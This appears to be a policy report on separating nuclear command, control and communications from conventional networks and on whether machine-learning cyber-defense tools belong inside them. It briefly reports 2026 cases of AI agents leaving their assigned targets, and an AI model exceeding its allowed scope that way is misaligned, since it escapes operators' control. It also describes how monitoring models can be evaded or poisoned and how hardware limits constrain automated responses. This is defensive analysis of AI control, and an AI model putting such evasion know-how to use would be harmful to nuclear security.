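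The CJADC2 network is still far from complete. In April 2025, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress, which suggests that the department could not say precisely how far it had got. In January 2026, Hays argued that NC3 modernization has to align with CJADC2. That June, *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026) still described CJADC2 as the framework behind the Army's network engineering.

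Commercial technology is entering NC3 in a similar way. The Air Force's budget documents in 2024 included about $68 million for research on using it there. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, contrasts this trend with the older nuclear space systems, which governments built as secret and sovereign. The article is an opinion piece, but the budget documents are consistent with the trend it describes. The Space Force also plans to spend billions of dollars on a dedicated successor to its protected nuclear communications satellites. The United States is therefore adding shared routes while keeping some dedicated ones, and a government seeking separation could still decide which shared routes nuclear forces must be able to do without.

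### Schneider's objection

The strongest objection to separation is that it could make a nuclear command system a better target. Schneider (2026) draws this conclusion from network theory, which represents a system as nodes, such as command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub.

Her argument begins with percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart as they lose parts. According to the theory, a network of many small nodes with several paths between them can lose a large share of its nodes and still work. In the simplest model, where nodes are linked at random and have an average of *c* links each, a large connected part survives until a fraction 1 − 1/*c* of the nodes is lost, which is three-quarters when *c* is four. A network in which everything passes through one hub fails when the hub does.

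She also argues that the shape of the network affects an attacker's confidence. If breaking one or two hubs would disable a whole nuclear system, an attacker has a reason to break them and then strike first. If the system is separate from conventional networks, the attacker also knows exactly what it is hitting. More nodes and paths make the result of an attack harder to predict, which discourages a planned first strike.

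When nuclear and conventional missions share a hub, it becomes an attractive target in a conventional war, which creates the danger that Acton describes. When they share many small nodes, no single node is as attractive a target, but the system becomes so complex that faults and intrusions have unexpected effects.

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Inadvertent use is the main danger | Accidental use is the main danger |
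| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate use is the main danger | Withstands cyberattacks best, but costs the most and works least efficiently |

The objection applies to the small, simple nuclear system that some advocates of isolation recommend. If its designers also reduce it to one or two centers, it moves into the bottom left of the table. Schneider notes that Cold War missile warning was similar, with a few satellites that rarely served conventional missions.

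Her steps have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Networks with a few hubs fail after fewer losses | Mathematics, and research on networks such as the internet |
| A confident attacker takes greater risks | The 2023 wargames, in which only teams with a working exploit used nuclear weapons |
| Separation makes an attacker more confident | Reasoning only |
| Shared hubs lead to inadvertent use | Reasoning, with no known case |
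| Shared complexity leads to accidental use | Theories of accidents in complex organizations |

The most important question here is whether separation affects an attacker's confidence in an exploit, and nobody has tested it. The wargame briefings gave teams an estimate of how well their exploit would work, but did not vary the layout of the enemy's network or whether it also served conventional forces. A real attacker might find a separate system harder to understand because there would be fewer ways to observe it.

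The table also compares kinds of nuclear use without giving overall probabilities. Deliberate use requires an attacker to break in and then decide to strike. In the invented example of the connected and isolated networks, isolation cuts the chance of a break-in by four-fifths, so it would raise the risk of deliberate use only if it made a successful intruder more than five times as likely to strike. Her argument therefore does not show that separation makes nuclear war more likely, but it gives a good reason not to concentrate a system while separating it.

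Even in the safest cell, many nodes help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose orders can travel by five routes and an attacker has a 20% chance of cutting each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a one in 3,000 chance of cutting all five. If there is also a 2% chance that all five share an exploitable flaw, that chance rises to about one in 50. Schneider makes the same point about shared chips and navigation systems. She expects attackers to struggle against varied platforms because each would require its own exploit and its own way in. Machine learning has made exploits easier to find, which weakens the protection from needing separate exploits more than the protection from needing separate access.

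### A separation that meets the objection

Dividing the system by function is the form of separation that holds up best against Schneider's argument. Sensors can stay shared, as long as there are many and they work on different principles, because a nuclear-only sensor would attract the same attacks. Several centers, separate from the joint networks and running different software, should interpret the sensor data. Each should receive it directly from the sensors over one-way links, since a center that depended on the joint data hub would also receive any false data planted there. Launch orders should travel by several dissimilar routes to receivers used only for that purpose. Commercial and joint networks could serve as extra routes, but the system would have to work without them.

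This arrangement combines isolation of the core with redundancy, but it would be expensive because a government would have to pay for several interpretation centers, each with its own staff and software, while continuing to build the joint network. Schneider's cheaper alternative is to keep a few hubs and defend them heavily. She calls this a risky bet because nobody can prove that the defenders will win, and it looks riskier as attack tools improve.

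Separation would also reduce efficiency somewhat. The centers would have less access to the joint network's data, so analysts would lose information that might explain an ambiguous signal, such as the movements of conventional forces. If two centers disagreed, officers would have little time to find out why. Gebara says the President must be able to reach a missile officer "in single-digit minutes". But a disagreement would at least show officers that something was wrong, while a single center could pass on false data without anybody noticing.

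The loss of control is the most serious drawback, because it affects the "never" half of the always/never requirement. States keep few command nodes partly to prevent a rogue official from launching a weapon, and Schneider regards the resulting fragility as a deliberate political choice. A government can limit the loss of control by adding nodes that can relay a launch order but not issue one. This works while the President is alive and in contact. To retaliate after losing its leaders, however, a state needs someone else with authority to order a launch, regardless of how its network is arranged.

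Other nuclear powers may not want to separate their systems even if the design is sound. Acton and colleagues expect cost to be a significant barrier for Russia. China may prefer to keep its systems entangled, because American commanders who cannot tell the nuclear ones from the conventional ones have a reason to leave both alone.

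## Whether defensive machine learning belongs inside the boundary

A state that isolated its NC3 and laid it out well would still have to defend the network inside. Exclusion, the form of separation that keeps machine learning out of NC3, would deny the defenders trained models for that job. Supporters of exclusion argue that a model gives an adversary one more thing to attack, while critics argue that defenders would be giving up a tool that attackers will have. Whether a model belongs inside depends heavily on its use, because one in a testing laboratory poses very different risks from one that can disconnect a missile field.

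### Four uses

The least intrusive use is searching code for flaws before installation, because the model never enters the command system. Engineers give the model a copy of the software, confirm the flaws it reports and install the corrected version.

A model that monitors a live network needs access to the traffic as it happens. It learns what ordinary traffic looks like and raises an alarm when it detects something unusual, such as a maintenance computer contacting a machine for the first time, and a person then investigates.

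Automatic response removes the person. Within seconds of an alarm, software cuts a connection, locks an account or sends traffic by another route.

A model that analyzes warning data combines radar and satellite readings to detect missiles. Detecting missiles is not a cyber operation, but exclusion still covers the model because it restricts what runs inside NC3, whatever the task.

| Use | Exclusion | Isolation | Non-targeting |
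|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code before installation | Allowed, if the model runs outside NC3 | Allowed, if the software enters by a controlled route | Allowed |
| Monitoring a live network | Forbidden | Allowed, if the tool runs entirely inside | Allowed |
| Automatic response | Forbidden | Allowed, if the tool runs entirely inside | Allowed, unless the response reaches into another state's NC3 |
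| Analyzing warning data | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Isolation exists to keep out attackers who work from elsewhere, and a sealed monitoring tool inside NC3 does not let them in. The tool is therefore consistent with the purpose of isolation, though a strict reader could object that it makes NC3 itself a network where machine-learning cyber tools run. Keeping the tool current is harder, because knowledge of new attacks comes from outside. Each update to the model has to cross the boundary, with the same risks as any other software update.

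### Where Avin and Amadae draw the line

Avin and Amadae's table lists measures for each target to protect it in peacetime, detect probing and respond to attack.

| Target | Rule on machine learning |
|---|---|
| Decision procedures, including crisis assessment and nuclear planning | Forbidden |
| NC3 | Forbidden |
| Nuclear intelligence and surveillance | Forbidden |
| Conventional intelligence and surveillance | Allowed for monitoring, but an entangled system counts as nuclear |
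| Personnel, public opinion, civilian infrastructure, supply chain | Allowed for monitoring |
| Research, testing, simulation and maintenance | No rule given |

The permission covers only detection, and nothing in Avin and Amadae's table allows a trained model to carry out the response to an attack. The clause on entangled systems also makes the ban much wider. It applies, for example, to a satellite that guides conventional missiles if that satellite also supports nuclear warning, and the United States has many such systems. Avin and Amadae are less strict about conventional surveillance in general, asking at a minimum for a risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis.

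The lack of a rule for testing also matters, because the search for flaws in new software would happen during testing. The proposal calls for engineers to test NC3 but does not name the tools, so a laboratory could use a trained model to look for flaws without breaking the ban.

### What American officials want

American officials want more machine learning in NC3, though they seldom talk about using it for cyber defense. In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" and asked for data scientists (quoted in Mishra and Reiner (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned artificial intelligence. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads the command, spoke about modernizing nuclear command at its annual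 symposium, and Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* lists the integration of artificial intelligence among the Pentagon's simultaneous projects.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, as saying at a 2025 Air Force symposium that without AI "we're going to lose". Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted AI to predict equipment failures and, she mentioned in passing, to find trends in cybersecurity data. She also said that AI in NC3 poses risks, which she hoped testing and oversight could reduce.

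More recent evidence suggests that cyber defense is moving ahead of other nuclear uses of AI. In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but that some had continued, including AI for NC3 cybersecurity. They did not describe the tools, so it is unclear whether these only raise alarms or can also act. A tool would breach exclusion if it trained on NC3's live traffic, but not if it only scanned a contractor's code.

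Exclusion would also mean removing some existing software. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, says that machine learning already has a role in testing the reliability of sensor data, communication channels and launch controls. It does not name any systems, but Mishra and Reiner name one, NORAD's Pathfinder tool, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

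The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims, from contracting records and commanders' statements, that AI is entering systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch, which goes beyond warning of missiles in flight. The article's tone is alarmed and it argues a case, but the distinction between detecting a launch and predicting one is useful. Sensors can confirm within minutes that a missile has left its silo, whereas a prediction is partly a guess about what a foreign leader intends.

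### The case for letting it in

Isolation does not stop every attack, and defenders can find the rest only by looking inside the network. A tool that uses written rules to recognize known attacks would miss an intruder who uses a new method. A trained model might detect that a computer was behaving strangely even if nobody had seen the method before, and attackers are using models to find new methods more easily.

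Faster detection can greatly reduce the share of time a network is compromised. Suppose intruders enter an isolated network once every 29 years on average, roughly the rate in the earlier invented example after attacks become cheaper. If an intruder stays hidden for five years, the network is compromised about 15% of the time. If monitoring with written rules finds the intruder after a year, the figure is about 3%, and if a trained model finds it after two months, about 0.6%. These numbers are also invented, but in this example ordinary monitoring could provide most of the gain, so a trained model has to be judged by what it adds to that.

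Models can also shorten the time that a flaw goes unfixed. A model that searches each update before installation makes it safer for an isolated network to accept updates, and it can search the old software for flaws before an adversary's model finds them. It would be less reliable at detecting malware that an intruder at a supplier had disguised. It also needs the code, which contractors do not always hand over.

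Some advocates want self-healing communications networks that detect a failed or compromised link and reroute messages without waiting for an operator. Similarly, Neuman argued that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the President to the forces, because signals will travel in so many directions that no human operator could tell which routes an enemy had compromised.

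This argument is weaker for launch orders than for other traffic. The Pentagon already sends a launch order by several routes at once, so nobody has to choose the best one. Video conferences and sensor data are too bulky to send that way, and automatic routing could help them. Neuman also wants a human to check the data, because he says there would otherwise be no way to know if it had been corrupted. But if operators can't tell which paths are safe, they can't check the software's choice of path either.

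### The case against

A monitoring tool needs data from many systems to be useful, which makes it a valuable target. Good security practice gives each component few functions and few inputs, but Avin and Amadae point out that autonomy requires extensive functionality and connections to many sources of data. If a state fed twenty separate command links into one monitoring center, an intruder in that center could observe all twenty and perhaps reach them. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* finds the same tension in non-nuclear command systems, where AI can improve resilience while the added connections widen the attack surface.

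An attacker could evade the tool by making small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, an intruder might adjust the size and timing of stolen data until it looked like routine status reports to a network monitor. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that training a model on such examples helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. Six years later, Mishra and Reiner still listed reliable resistance to this kind of manipulation among the unsolved technical difficulties. Attackers usually need a copy of the model or many attempts to get the changes right. An isolated network prevents repeated attempts, but if the state uses a commercial product, the attacker may be able to buy a copy.

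An attacker can also corrupt a model earlier, during training, by altering the examples it learns from. A monitor that learns from a network's own traffic is especially exposed, because if an intruder is already there, the monitor will learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. Operators who assume that someone has already broken in, as both Harvey and Wehsener and colleagues recommend, cannot be sure that the training data is clean. Wehsener and colleagues also found that poisoned data could lead to paralysis or inadvertent escalation, since leaders who know that some of their information may be false have reason to doubt all of it.

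Engineers cannot check a trained model as thoroughly as they can check a small conventional program. A model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that a person could not turn those numbers into understandable rules by examining them. He adds that models find correlations and cannot by themselves explain causes. An officer would learn that some traffic was unusual, but not whether a spy, a saboteur or a faulty router had produced it. Formal verification offers little help, because it requires an exact specification and nobody can write one for "suspicious". Mishra and Reiner also mention the shortage of military training data. That shortage must be worst for attacks on NC3, since there are no public examples of them.

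Most of these objections apply only weakly to using machine learning to search code for flaws before it is installed. A manipulated or badly trained model might miss a flaw, but the software would be no worse than if nobody had used the model, as long as engineers kept up their other tests.

Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report. Recognizing the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. The error in his example depends partly on where the AI gets its data. A model that received data directly from the sensors, and not from the computer that held the tape, would have detected no missiles. A model that relied on that computer would have added unwarranted confidence in the false alarm.

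A model inside the boundary might help people check data faster. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, observes that existing early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Time is short enough for such improvements to matter. But the more a model summarizes, the less its users can check for themselves, and Wehsener and colleagues warn that analysts and policymakers often see only the output, without knowing which data produced it.

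### One hundred false alarms a day

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring tool examines one million events a day, such as logins, file transfers and messages, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If a real intrusion occurs on one day a year and the tool flags nine of the events the intrusion produces, only about one in 4,000 of the alarms that staff receive will be real.

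Having a person review every alarm is tiresome but workable. At 15 minutes each, 100 alarms a day take 25 hours of work, a little more than three eight-hour shifts. The larger danger is that staff will stop taking alarms seriously.

Automatic response changes the consequences of a false alarm. Suppose that 1% of the events occur on links that carry launch orders, and that the tool cuts a link whenever it flags something there. It will wrongly cut a launch link about once a day. If each cut lasts ten minutes, a launch link is down less than 1% of the time and other routes remain, which may look acceptable.

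False alarms would be more frequent in a crisis, though, when commanders send more messages, rarely used stations come on the air, and crews switch on backup equipment. All of this differs from the peacetime traffic the model was trained on. If the false-alarm rate on the launch links rose to 1%, the tool would make 100 wrongful cuts a day, enough to keep some launch link down for up to 1,000 of the day's 1,440 minutes. An adversary who knew what set off the tool could also provoke cuts by imitating an intrusion, without completing one.

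A state could demand a much lower rate, but it would be difficult to prove that the tool met it. To wrongly cut launch links no more than once in ten years, the tool could make at most one mistake in about 36 million harmless events, a rate some 3,650 times lower than 0.01%. By a standard statistical rule, testers who wanted 95% confidence that the error rate was below that level would have to see about three times as many events, or 110 million, without a single error. The launch links would take about 30 years to carry that much traffic. Testers could generate artificial traffic much faster, but they would have to guess what traffic in a nuclear crisis would look like.

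The arithmetic applies to any detector, including one that follows written rules. But engineers can read a written rule and work out in advance what will trigger it. A device that rejects every message in the wrong format will treat a genuine order the same way in a crisis as on an ordinary day, and nobody can promise that a trained model will be as consistent.

### Weighing each use separately

Lin rejects a general ban. He thinks most serious proposals lie between the absurd, such as letting a model decide on a launch, and the uncontroversial, such as word processors that complete a typist's words. He lists six conditions that make a use less risky: the stakes are low, the commercial world is pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against a clear truth, the rest of the system works without the model, and independent safeguards can limit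 the worst consequences of a failure. He does not apply these conditions to network defense, but they apply to the four uses roughly as follows.

| Condition | Searching code | Monitoring | Automatic response | Warning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Time for human review | Yes | Usually | No | Minutes at most |
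| Clear truth to compare with | For reported flaws | Partly | Partly | For launches, not intentions |
| System works without it | Yes | Yes | If staff can override it | If the older displays remain |
| Independent safeguards | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes, other sensors and staff |

Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, though he does not want policymakers to add the conditions into a score, since they measure different things. That guidance could mislead, because automatic response might meet three or four conditions and still be a bad idea on a launch link, where failing the first one means a President's order may not arrive. A state would do better to treat some conditions as requirements.

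Avin and Amadae, who propose a ban, disagree with Lin less than they seem to. Neither position rules out using models to search code in a laboratory, and both allow models to help vet staff. Lin suggests a program that continuously flags worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons, for a person to review. Under his conditions, automatically cutting launch links would be very hard to justify. They mainly disagree about using models for monitoring inside the network and with warning data, which Avin and Amadae would forbid and Lin would judge by the details.

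The case for Lin's position on monitoring is stronger than it was in 2019, because attackers' models have improved so much that refusing the tool is now riskier. The advantage of Avin and Amadae's ban is that it does not weaken over time. Under a case-by-case policy, officials may approve twenty tools that each look reasonable alone, and nobody may assess the connections they create together. A ban is also easier to write into procurement rules.

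### Middle courses

A state could use trained models only outside the boundary, to search software before installation, watch its suppliers' networks and help vet its staff. None of this would breach exclusion. The state could also send a copy of NC3's traffic over a one-way link to a separate network, where a model would look for intruders. The model could not touch the command system, and staff would report its findings by telephone. However, an intruder in the outside network could learn a great deal from the copy about how NC3 works, so the state would have to protect that network almost as carefully as NC3 itself. An intruder already inside NC3 could also use the link to send secrets out, though only as far as the outside network.

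Another possibility is a model inside the network that can advise but not act. This avoids the wrongful cuts, but its value depends on how people treat the advice, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lin worries about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's conclusions, as do Horowitz and colleagues. But in the exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran with government officials and AI researchers, players trusted human advisers more than AI tools and discounted the tools' advice. Officers who see 100 false alarms a day may well ignore the real one, but in a crisis they may take an unexplained alarm as proof that an attack on their command system has begun. Staff would need to know how often the tool is wrong, and commanders should not treat one of its alarms as grounds for putting forces on alert.

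Independent backups that do not use machine learning are a safeguard in case the model fails or an attacker fools it. Mishra and Reiner describe deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and note that nuclear planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. Horowitz and colleagues report that nuclear forces have used rule-based automation for decades, and that it performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. Because the two kinds of software therefore tend to fail in different circumstances, there is good reason to have both, as long as the model cannot switch off the backup. The staff also have to practice without the model, or they will not be able to use the backup when they need it.

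If a state allows automatic response, a simple fixed device could limit what the model can do. The device might let the model cut office and maintenance connections freely but only one launch route at a time, and restore that route after a few minutes unless a person objects. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 20% chance of cutting each of five independent routes, and so about a one in 3,000 chance of cutting them all. If the attacker can trick the model into cutting one route, the chance of losing the other four is one in 625. That is five times worse, but far better than if the model could be tricked into cutting all five. Because the device enforces only a few short rules, engineers could check it thoroughly.

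The pressure to loosen such limits would be greatest in a crisis, when alarms multiply and the staff cannot keep up. Horowitz and colleagues argue that countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation, so a government that thinks its forces are vulnerable may give its software more authority just when false alarms are most likely. If only a policy restricts the model to advising, an order can lift that restriction within minutes. This is a reason to build the limit into the hardware, where changing it takes a technician, spare parts and time.

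## Rules and institutions within a nuclear-armed state

A hardware limit protects only the systems officials choose to install it in. For separation to last, somebody has to decide which systems count as nuclear, write the boundary into contracts, test it, rule on requests to cross it, and keep the state's hackers out of foreign NC3 unless political leaders approve. In the United States, different offices are responsible for these tasks.

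| Task | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Deciding which systems count as nuclear | Strategic Command, with the services that own the systems |
| Writing the boundary into contracts | The services and the Pentagon's acquisition officials |
| Testing the boundary | The heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command; the Pentagon's operational test office |
| Approving exceptions | Nobody, under the main statutes on NC3 |
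| Approving cyber operations against foreign NC3 | The President, and whoever he delegates the decision to |

### Drawing the boundary

American doctrine defines nuclear command and control as the President's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, and nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) as the means of exercising it. These definitions don't tell an engineer whether a particular server is part of NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a very large number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing imagery with AI. He wants any study of AI's nuclear risks to include these connected systems.

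The main statute on the cyber defenses of US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code. The text on FindLaw defines an "intrusion" and an "anomaly" but not the nuclear command and control system in which they might occur.

Even specialists can disagree about the facts because it is unclear which systems count as part of NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's statement to Congress the same year, or with NORAD's Pathfinder tool. Pathfinder conflicts with Shanahan's claim only if a tool that combines warning data is part of NC3, rather than a separate system that supports it.

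The services have mixed incentives when they decide which systems to list as nuclear. A nuclear label can protect a program's budget, but under separation it would bring stricter rules, so a service might leave off a system it wanted to connect to everything else. Strategic Command has overseen NC3's operations and requirements since 2018 and could overrule the services, but it also wants more AI in NC3.

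A state could keep two lists of systems. Strict rules would apply to the core systems, which must work for a launch order to get through or for a warning to reach the President. Owners of systems that feed the core would only have to disclose any trained models they use. Shanahan similarly says that leaders should require disclosure of generative AI in any assessment that supports nuclear options. He worries that an analyst might use a model for an ordinary intelligence summary, and that its conclusions might later enter nuclear planning without anyone knowing where they came from.

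The boundary also has to account for staff. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, they warn that an adversary could use commercial data and AI to identify people with nuclear duties and deceive or blackmail them through personal email, texts and calls. The target may be the only person who sees those messages. A list of approved computers doesn't prevent this, so the state needs rules about phones and a way for staff to report strange approaches without harming their careers.

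### Putting it into contracts

Contractors build most of the equipment to contract specifications. To enforce separation, a contract would have to require the supplier to declare every trained model in the product, list every connection the product can make, hand over the code for inspection, and get permission before adding a model in a later update. The last condition matters because a supplier could otherwise turn an ordinary monitoring program into a machine-learning one through routine maintenance.

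Congress already uses nuclear contracts to impose requirements. Section 499a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires relevant contracts for nuclear forces signed after December 11, 2017 to include standards for collecting cost, program and technical data. The data help officials estimate costs. The section does not regulate trained models, but a similar clause could.

Another law in the notes to Title 10 may settle the dispute over exclusion, though its text does not mention it. The law sets up a team of senior officers from the services, Strategic Command, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to improve NC3's cyber defense. The team's plan must follow "zero trust", an approach in which no user or machine gets access merely because it is inside the network. The plan must also be based on analysis of data from devices and networks across the system, and on tools for quickly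 investigating and repairing a breach.

Zero trust fits Harvey's advice to assume that the adversary is already inside. The other two requirements push toward machine learning, because companies sell trained models to sort large amounts of network data quickly. Collecting that data in one place would also create a hub that an attacker would want to reach. The law neither requires nor forbids a trained model, so these officers could decide whether to use one through their choice of products. The team's mandate ends in October 2028 unless the Secretary of Defense extends it.

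Congress can make a rule more permanent by writing it into Title 10. For years it put a ban on deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles into each annual defense act. The act for 2026 moved that minimum into Title 10, where it stays until a later Congress removes it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Congress could put a rule on NC3's connections there too, but the executive might not obey it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, a commentary critical of the administration, reports that officials have refused to follow some provisions of the 2026 act or denied that Congress had the power to impose them.

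### Testing it by staged attack

Under section 499, the commanders of Strategic Command and Cyber Command must jointly assess, at least once a year, whether the nuclear command and control system could keep operating during a cyberattack by Russia, China or another serious threat. Each commander must state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent would work against a top-tier attacker. The report passes through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an oversight council and the Secretary of Defense, and must reach Congress within 90 days. The council and the Secretary may add comments, which go to Congress along with the commanders' report.

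The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must also brief Congress every quarter on intrusions and anomalies in NC3, including breaches at contractors that exposed its design. If there were none, they must say so. All these duties end on December 31, 2032.

The assessment process has had some effect. The first assessment is classified, but Breaking Defense (2020) reported that it worried Congress. Section 1747 of the defense authorization act for 2021 then required the Pentagon to plan by October 2021 how it would carry out the assessment's recommendations. The department also had to decide who defends nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where to place teams and sensors, and who oversees the work.

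The assessment measures whether NC3 would keep working, not whether it is separate from other systems. A system with hundreds of outside connections might do well if it had excellent backups. The commanders could also pass a system that reliably delivers messages under attack but might accept a false one, although the law allows them to check for that too.

Strategic Command is judging its own work when it assesses nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It runs the forces that depend on NC3, and a low grade would mean admitting that the deterrent might fail. Cyber Command has less to lose from a low grade and knows how attackers think, but it has a different conflict of interest. If one of its models found a flaw in a router that American and Russian command systems both use, reporting the flaw would protect the American system, but the manufacturer's fix would also reach the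 Russian one, and Cyber Command would lose a way into it. The NSA, which has usually been headed by the same officer as Cyber Command, faces the same choice.

An outside tester would help, and the Pentagon's operational test office has no stake in NC3. But this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

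Two test teams that do not talk to each other can also compare their findings to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 unauthorized paths into a command network, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's paths, so its 10 are probably about half of all the paths, which suggests a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which would leave about four undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

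Testers should use trained models, because attackers will, but only on a laboratory copy of the network. After the 2026 cases in which agents left their assigned targets, few commanders would want one running on launch circuits.

### Approving exceptions

People will ask for exceptions to any strict boundary. A contractor may need remote access to fix a fault, or a commander in a crisis may want a new data feed within hours. If the rules provide no way to request an exception, people will probably connect systems without asking.

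How long an exception lasts matters as much as how often officials grant one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they approve 20 a year and each stays open for five years, so about 100 are open at any time. If each has a 0.1% chance a year of letting in an intruder, the chance of at least one break-in is about 9.5% a year. If exceptions expire after six months, only ten will be open, and the chance falls to about 1%.

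Each exception should have an expiry date and the name of the person who approved it. That person should not be the one who requested it, so the program office that owns the system should not make the decision. The oversight council in section 499 would be better placed to make it. Congress could learn about exceptions through the existing quarterly briefings, which are now required to cover only intrusions and anomalies.

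Some rules should have no exceptions. The framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 for AI in national security prohibited removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a President's decision on nuclear use, and it allowed no waivers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. A ban on any live link between the internet and a launch receiver could also have no exceptions. A ban on trained models everywhere in NC3 would probably not last without them, because its supporters would have to defend it each time it ruled out a useful tool.

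### What the laws on human control require

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025, a policy statement on nuclear safeguards, is the main American statute on AI and nuclear weapons. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, lists three things that AI might affect: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a President's decision requires positive human action.

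The second comes closest to separation. A trained model that judged whether an emergency action message was genuine would be hard to reconcile with it. But the section uses "should", sets no penalty and assigns no office to check compliance. It also opens by stating that machine learning can strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, which is nearly the opposite of exclusion. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in both.

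The NDAA for 2026 deals more with AI in general. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed its adoption. One creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI systems. Another, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, calls for a policy to protect against threats unique to machine learning. That policy could address manipulated models in NC3. The nuclear provisions that the Federation of American Scientists singled out in the act concern missiles, bombers and new warheads.

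The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act contains a stronger rule on launch, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt a ban on AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft would also create a repository of AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses across the military. The repository might do more than the launch ban to keep cyber operations separate from nuclear command and control, since it could record cases in which an agent came close to entering a nuclear network but did not.

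The House passed its version of the defense bill in July 2026, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version the same month to protest the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January.

Like the existing commitments to human control, the launch ban would not require separation.

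### How a fail-safe review works

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could be used by mistake, without authority or on false information. The review mostly covers the "never" half of the always/never requirement, along with genuine orders given because of a false warning, whereas the yearly cyber assessment under Section 499 mostly covers the "always" half.

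The reviewers should come from outside the commands that run the weapons and have clearance to see everything. They follow a warning from the sensor to the President and an order from the President to the crew, looking at each step for faults, deceptions or rogue actions that could lead to a launch. In the hypothetical state whose warning center shared a maintenance network with a machine-learning security agent, reviewers would miss the shared network if they checked only launch authority and didn't also trace the data.

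The United States set up a review of this kind in 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a small independent committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In the defense authorization act for 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems. The mandate is public, but the government has good reason to classify detailed findings, which would describe weaknesses in the arsenal.

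In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of reviews in which every nuclear-armed state examines how AI affects its nuclear systems, including through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Williams argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

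Her article argues for reviews and does not report the results of one, but its point about expertise is convincing. The people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models, so neither group could do the review alone. Shanahan similarly wants experts from technology companies to help with his proposed studies.

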